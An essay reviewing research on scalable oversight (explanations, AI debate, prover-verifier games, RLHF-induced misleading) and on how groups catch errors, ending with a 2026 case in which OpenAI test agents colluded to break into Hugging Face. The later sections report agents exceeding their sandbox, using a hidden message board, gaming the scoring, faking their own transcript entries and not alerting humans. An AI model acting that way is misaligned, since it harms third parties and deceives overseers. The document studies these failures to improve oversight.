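*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) includes a more encouraging fact-checking study, in which explanations did not increase over-reliance and users often checked the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. This is compatible with the 2025 experiment, where people who had both sources and explanations did no worse on wrong answers than people who had neither. Explanations seem to do the most harm when people have no sources to check them against.

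Warnings haven't solved the problem either. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), summarises an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure about, or advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model, as you would expect if they had just become more suspicious of it. In some versions, participants were more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

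Questioning a model can work better than reading a single explanation. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either they or the model did alone. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could also ask as many questions as they liked, but they would have done better by accepting the model's first answers.

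### Two AI advocates and a judge

A person who can't check an expert's answer may still be able to judge an argument between two experts. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped each system would expose the other's false claims, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

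In the original proposal, the judge has to settle only one small part of the dispute. For example, if two chess engines disagree about whether White can force checkmate, they can play the position out. A judge who knows only what checkmate looks like can then see which engine was right, although she couldn't have evaluated the starting position.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. Over three rounds, the debaters argued for two different answers and quoted passages, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the story. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge questions it.

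| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two AIs | 88% | 76% |

Debate clearly made judgments more accurate. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy further, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With a single adviser, however, greater persuasiveness made the AI judge less accurate. Human judges also had a good idea of when they were right. If they had set aside the 35% of static debates in which they were less than 75% confident, they would have been 94% accurate on the rest.

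However, AI judges that could read the story scored 92.5% on similar questions, so accepting the answer of an AI that had read it would probably have been more accurate than judging a debate. Supporters of debate can reply that debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the AI's own answer. Debate looks much better than relying on one adviser who may be lying.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. On tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than unaided. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

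The results were much weaker when the judge and the debaters had the same information. The table covers the text-only tasks of this kind, with Gemini Pro 1.5 in both debater roles.

| AI judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

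Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI chose which answer to defend, as an ordinary adviser would. Judges were good at accepting a single adviser's right answers but bad at rejecting its wrong ones. When a second AI argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On the text-only tasks, the adviser chose the right answer 84% of the time, so rejecting one more percentage point of its right answers cancels out the gain from rejecting about five more percentage points of its wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were less accurate overall with a debate than with the single adviser.

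### Newer debate experiments

Khan's main result has held up for judges who lack information, but research on judges who have all the information but less ability is still unsettled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports that people benefit from debates in ways that weaker models don't. If so, Kenton's experiments may underestimate how much debate would help human judges. Human judges also did better than AI judges in all of Khan's comparisons. The 2026 paper cites one study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers, and another in which training raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

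Several 2026 experiments used debate to decide which answers to reward a model for during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* let the judge see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the judge wasn't missing any text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a weakened judge did better when the first debater could respond to the second debater's criticism. Training with the weakened judge and this extra turn achieved nearly the same accuracy as training with a standard judge and no extra turn.

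Weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of advisers. If both advisers reached the same wrong conclusion, the judge would see no sign of disagreement.

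All the judges in those training and cooperation experiments were AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites 2025 work on four kinds of oversight game, including debate, in which every method became less successful as the overseen system became stronger.

### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this by repeating three steps:

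1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. They trained a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker.

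Training the helpful prover to write legible solutions can leave it less accurate than training it only to give correct answers, because it gets no credit for a correct solution that the verifier wrongly rejects. Measuring the difference would require training the same model both ways and comparing the results, since the prover's improvement during training doesn't show it.

A more serious problem is that people became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Because the method made one model easier to check and another better at deceiving people, it helps only if developers can be sure that the model they release learned the helpful role.

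Ordinary training may unintentionally push a model towards the sneaky role. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the researchers then rewarded models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On questions about a text, evaluators often said they were unsure because the explanations weren't convincing. People therefore can't reliably judge whether an answer is right by how convincing its explanation is.

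The persuasiveness of current models makes this worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage came mainly from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI restricted to writing at human speed and length.

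A conversation with one persuasive AI is more like Khan's consultancy, where persuasiveness did harm, than like a debate. A second AI might answer the first one's claims as quickly as the first made them. But Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, partly because AI judges favoured longer arguments. Their results don't show how well people would judge two systems that could each write as much as they liked.

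### Was the AI really better than its judge?

Most of these experiments are meant to shed light on supervising systems that are better than people, but few of them used one.

| Experiment | The AI's advantage over the person or judge |
|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | None overall, because the researchers matched its accuracy to people's |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | None overall: it was right 80% of the time, and people solved 83.5% of the mazes alone in pilot tests |
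| Khan and colleagues | It had read the story |
| Kenton and colleagues, tasks without a hidden article | In most cases a stronger model than the judge, but the judge was also an AI |
| Recchia and colleagues | It answered these questions more accurately than the participants, but not better than experts |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | It was more persuasive than expert persuaders |

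The only clearly superhuman systems in the table were superhuman at persuasion, and that experiment didn't ask people to catch errors. An older study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl is more relevant because its AI outperformed top players, according to Bansal and colleagues. They count it among the studies in which the AI would have done better without people. Fok and Weld, two of those colleagues, later listed what appears to be the same study as one where people and the AI did better together. The study did not report the AI's exact performance, so it provides little evidence either way.

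Withholding information from a judge is a poor way to simulate an AI that is more capable than the judge. Khan's judges could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story. They lacked a few facts, and when a debater quoted the right passage, they understood it immediately. A grandmaster studying one of AlphaZero's moves already sees the whole board, so there is no hidden information to quote, yet the grandmaster may still not understand why the move works.

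Debate might overcome this by breaking a hard question into easier ones. An engine arguing that a queen sacrifice fails can name the best reply, the other engine can answer it, and eventually one side may lose a piece. But if the debate is about whether White's attack will be dangerous in 30 moves, the judge may never reach a position she can evaluate. Debate also requires the honest debater to find the flaw in its opponent's argument, which it may not be able to do.

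Chess endings would allow a fairer test. Researchers could choose seven-piece positions whose results are known from a tablebase, and have two engines without access to it argue over whether each is a win or a draw. Club players would judge the arguments with the board in front of them. The researchers should compare the players' accuracy with their accuracy when they work alone, when one engine advises them, and when they simply accept that engine's verdict. Debate experiments often leave out the last comparison, which shows whether the judge can correct the system.

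### Reading and naming what a model knows

People can try to read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, instead of an explanation written for them. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked users how they looked for errors in these long texts. Some examined the initial plan and others the key assumptions, but many felt overloaded and struggled to connect the steps when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Users often checked the answer by searching the web or using their own knowledge. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

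Some of the concepts a model uses may also have no name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines need new words for concepts they don't share. They gave a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so the experiment didn't test whether a new word could teach anyone an unfamiliar idea, and naming AlphaZero's chess concepts would be much harder.

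Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) also propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model helps a person understand it by tracking what the person knows during a conversation and adapting its explanations. They accept that this approach may leave things out and is less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. A model that tracks what a person misunderstands could use that information to mislead her as well as to teach her, and in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment people became worse at noticing when a model was misleading them. She could better check what the model taught her by applying it to problems whose answers she can verify without the model.

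## Understanding shared across an institution

The experiments on explanations mostly tested one person at a time, but hospitals, laboratories and governments divide their work among many people. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet airlines maintain their planes safely. Perhaps no individual needs to understand a superhuman system either, as long as a group understands it collectively.

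### Experts, crews and forgotten results

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, and many could not have checked their colleagues' parts of it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. He also argued that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because a layperson who insists on judging the evidence will usually judge it less well than the expert would.

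This explains why people can reasonably use work they can't check, provided they have good reason to think the expert is competent and honest, but it doesn't explain how the group catches mistakes. If all 99 physicists trust one another and one of them has miscalibrated a detector, the error goes into the paper.

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship, describes a group that catches mistakes. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. Three lines should meet at the ship's position. If they form a large triangle instead, the plotter knows something is wrong without having seen any of the landmarks.

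When the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the crew had to calculate each bearing by hand:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation.

The relative bearing is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. After dozens of these sums, the crew had settled on an efficient way to divide the steps without anyone planning it. Hutchins also noticed that sailors usually take bearings before they learn to plot, so a plotter knows the bearing taker's job and can often tell when a report is implausible.

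Philosophers disagree about whether a group can know or understand something that none of its members does. Alexander Bird imagines a scientist who publishes a result that everyone then forgets, and argues that the scientific community still knows it because anyone who needs it can look it up. Jennifer Lackey objects that a community can't act on a result that none of its members has in mind. Her objection is even stronger for understanding. Anyone can look up a position in a chess tablebase, but that doesn't mean chess players collectively understand the ending.

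People can correct a system without settling this dispute. A crew can catch a bad bearing whether or not it "understands" navigation in some sense that its members don't. But it needs someone to notice that the plotted bearings form too large a triangle, and someone who is able to stop the ship.

### A proof spread over thousands of pages

Mathematicians have long relied on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that probably no one person has checked in full. A group is a collection of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Under the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof takes up more than 10,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about 100 authors.

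Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But the part about "quasithin" groups relied on an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason, which specialists later realised was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith wrote a new proof of that part, which ran to more than 1,200 pages and appeared in 2004. Mathematicians had therefore been citing a theorem that nobody had completely proved for about twenty years. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired a smaller omission, caused by an old miscalculation about one of the 26 exceptions.

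Anyone could have found out that Mason's manuscript was unpublished, but only a specialist could tell that the rest of the proof needed it and that finishing it would be hard. The mathematicians who used the theorem in their own work were relying, as Hardwig described, on a few dozen specialists whom they could not check. Those specialists eventually found the gap and closed it.

The people who understood the proof were getting old. Gorenstein died in 1992, about ten years after he, Richard Lyons and Solomon had begun to write a simpler proof in one place. Others joined them, and volumes were still appearing in the 2020s. In 2015 the journalist Stephen Ornes reported the experts' fear that nobody would understand the proof after they died. A young mathematician has little reason to spend years learning the proof of a result everybody already accepts.

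The pages of the proof would survive, but nobody would know which steps mattered or how to repair a gap. Software could remove some of the danger. In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a computer-checked version of one important part of the proof after six years. A full version would show that the theorem is true, but it would not train anyone to repair or extend the argument. The AI proofs of 2026 started out in the condition these experts feared for their own proof, because a computer had checked them but nobody understood them.

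### Committees for AI mathematics

Mathematicians responded to those proofs partly by organising. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement. According to NPR, it criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Another text, the 11-page Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, raises the concern that AI systems make subtle errors that are hard to spot, according to Scientific American. Policies requiring extra scrutiny of AI proofs could help to catch these errors.

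OpenAI responded to the medallists' statement by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group to help it review and publish new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the statement. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new mathematics, so the group can help people work through the backlog of AI results but has no formal say in how quickly it grows. OpenAI released about 700 results at once the following month.

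OpenAI's claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory went to a different body, a "shepherding committee" of five physicists. The physicists have said they want to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. Waiting could save other people from studying 1,147 pages that turn out to be wrong, but it leaves very few people to check them. If the five divided the pages equally, each would read about 230, and each page would have only one reader. For every page to have two readers, each physicist would have to read about 460.

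Physicists may also not be the most natural choice to check it. Hindustan Times points out that many of them assume Yang–Mills theory is sound because its predictions match experiments, while mathematicians want a rigorous proof. Individual physicists can be as rigorous as mathematicians, but a larger group that includes mathematicians would be more likely to notice a missing step.

An outside team discovered that the Navier–Stokes paper and code contained different arguments because OpenAI had published both. Nobody outside the committee can look for a similar problem in the Yang–Mills proof. A reasonable compromise would be to release the proof with a clear warning that it is still unconfirmed, as OpenAI did with the unformalised results it published in October.

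### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble.

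According to OpenAI's own technical report, different employees had seen different parts of the problem.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test, and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
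| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. On Bird's view, OpenAI arguably knew about the board by then, since some of its employees did. Lackey's objection fits the case better, because the people who decided to restart the tests could not act on information that hadn't reached them.

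OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out the last part of what had happened by comparing their records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating its own break-in. Each company had recognised an intrusion, and the overlap showed that it was probably the same one.

### Six days with the agents' records

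OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat without being caught. They were wrong about the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

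The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They first had about 80 transcripts of individual agents' work, then about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they traced a random sample of messages back to their authors, they found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited them back to see nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler search. This time they could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and most of the rest to a particular agent.

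The investigators discovered only on their third visit, with the extra records, that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. They found such entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although all the fakes they saw were small tests and easy to recognise.

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all of them would take one person about 65 working years.

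Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using computing credits worth about $400,000. These agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, classified messages and suggested passages for people to read. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

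The terms of the inquiry limited it too. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the credits and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, and the inquiry did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

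### A rule for stopping without understanding

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. It is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI published these plans on the same day as the outside report, which had not assessed them, so it is unclear how much the investigators influenced them.

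The most useful change may be the new rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the test, whereas the new rule would let them act before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing. It will lead to more false alarms, but pausing a test usually does far less harm than a break-in at another company.

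OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used this incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a new incident would be a harder test.

A group has several chances to fail between noticing an error and correcting it. Suppose someone notices 90% of a system's serious errors, and in 70% of those cases somebody sees why the error matters. The warning reaches a person with authority 60% of the time, and that person acts soon enough 80% of the time. The share of errors that the group corrects is

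0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30.

In the override formula, h is 0.3 for a group whose members notice 90% of the errors. Better detection would raise h to 0.34 at most, while getting every warning to the right person would raise it to 0.5.

People notice errors when they can see the records and don't all depend on the same source. They see why an error matters when they know something about one another's work, as Hutchins's plotter did and as OpenAI's response leaders apparently did not. This overlap means paying two people to know the same thing, which looks wasteful until something goes wrong. To act soon enough, people need time as well as authority. The experts on simple groups could take twenty years to close a gap in their proof because the delay harmed no one, but OpenAI had about two weeks between the alert in June and the break-in.

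### When AI reads the record

The strongest objection to relying on a group is that its members may all be relying on AI. If an AI system summarises the evidence for each department, ten people may agree only because they all read the same mistake. The inquiry came close to this, because GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also made up roughly 5% of those involved in the attack.

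The investigators noticed that the AI reader tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent, asked to review the case, said that the original account might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

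Using several AI systems to check one another helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each system misses 20% of the serious incidents in a record. If their misses are unrelated, three systems together will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the incidents. But if half of each system's misses are incidents that no system recognises, the three together will miss at least 10%, and adding more systems can't reduce the figure below that.

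Different systems can share a blind spot. The ring attack in Go beat several programs from different developers. Systems can also lose their independence by communicating. Hutchins used computer simulations to show that when members of a group influence one another strongly from the start, they may all settle on the same interpretation even if the evidence favours another. AI checkers should therefore report their findings before they see one another's. They should preferably also come from different companies, though even then they may have learned from much of the same text.

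An AI reader's claim that something happened is easier to check than its claim that nothing did. To support a claim that an agent considered alerting a human, the AI reader can point to the passage, and an investigator can read it in a minute. There is no such passage for a claim that no agent succeeded in altering the permanent logs. The investigators' early search for deception missed the faked entries, which shows that a clean result can be weak evidence. They should therefore be more confident in claims about what the agents did than in claims that something never happened.

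Researchers could measure how independent AI checkers are by planting 100 known incidents in a set of transcripts. If two systems each miss 20 and their misses are unrelated, they should have about four misses in common. If they miss the same 15, the second system adds little. People would have to write the planted incidents themselves, or take them from cases they investigated without AI, because incidents written by one of the systems might be the kind that system easily spots.
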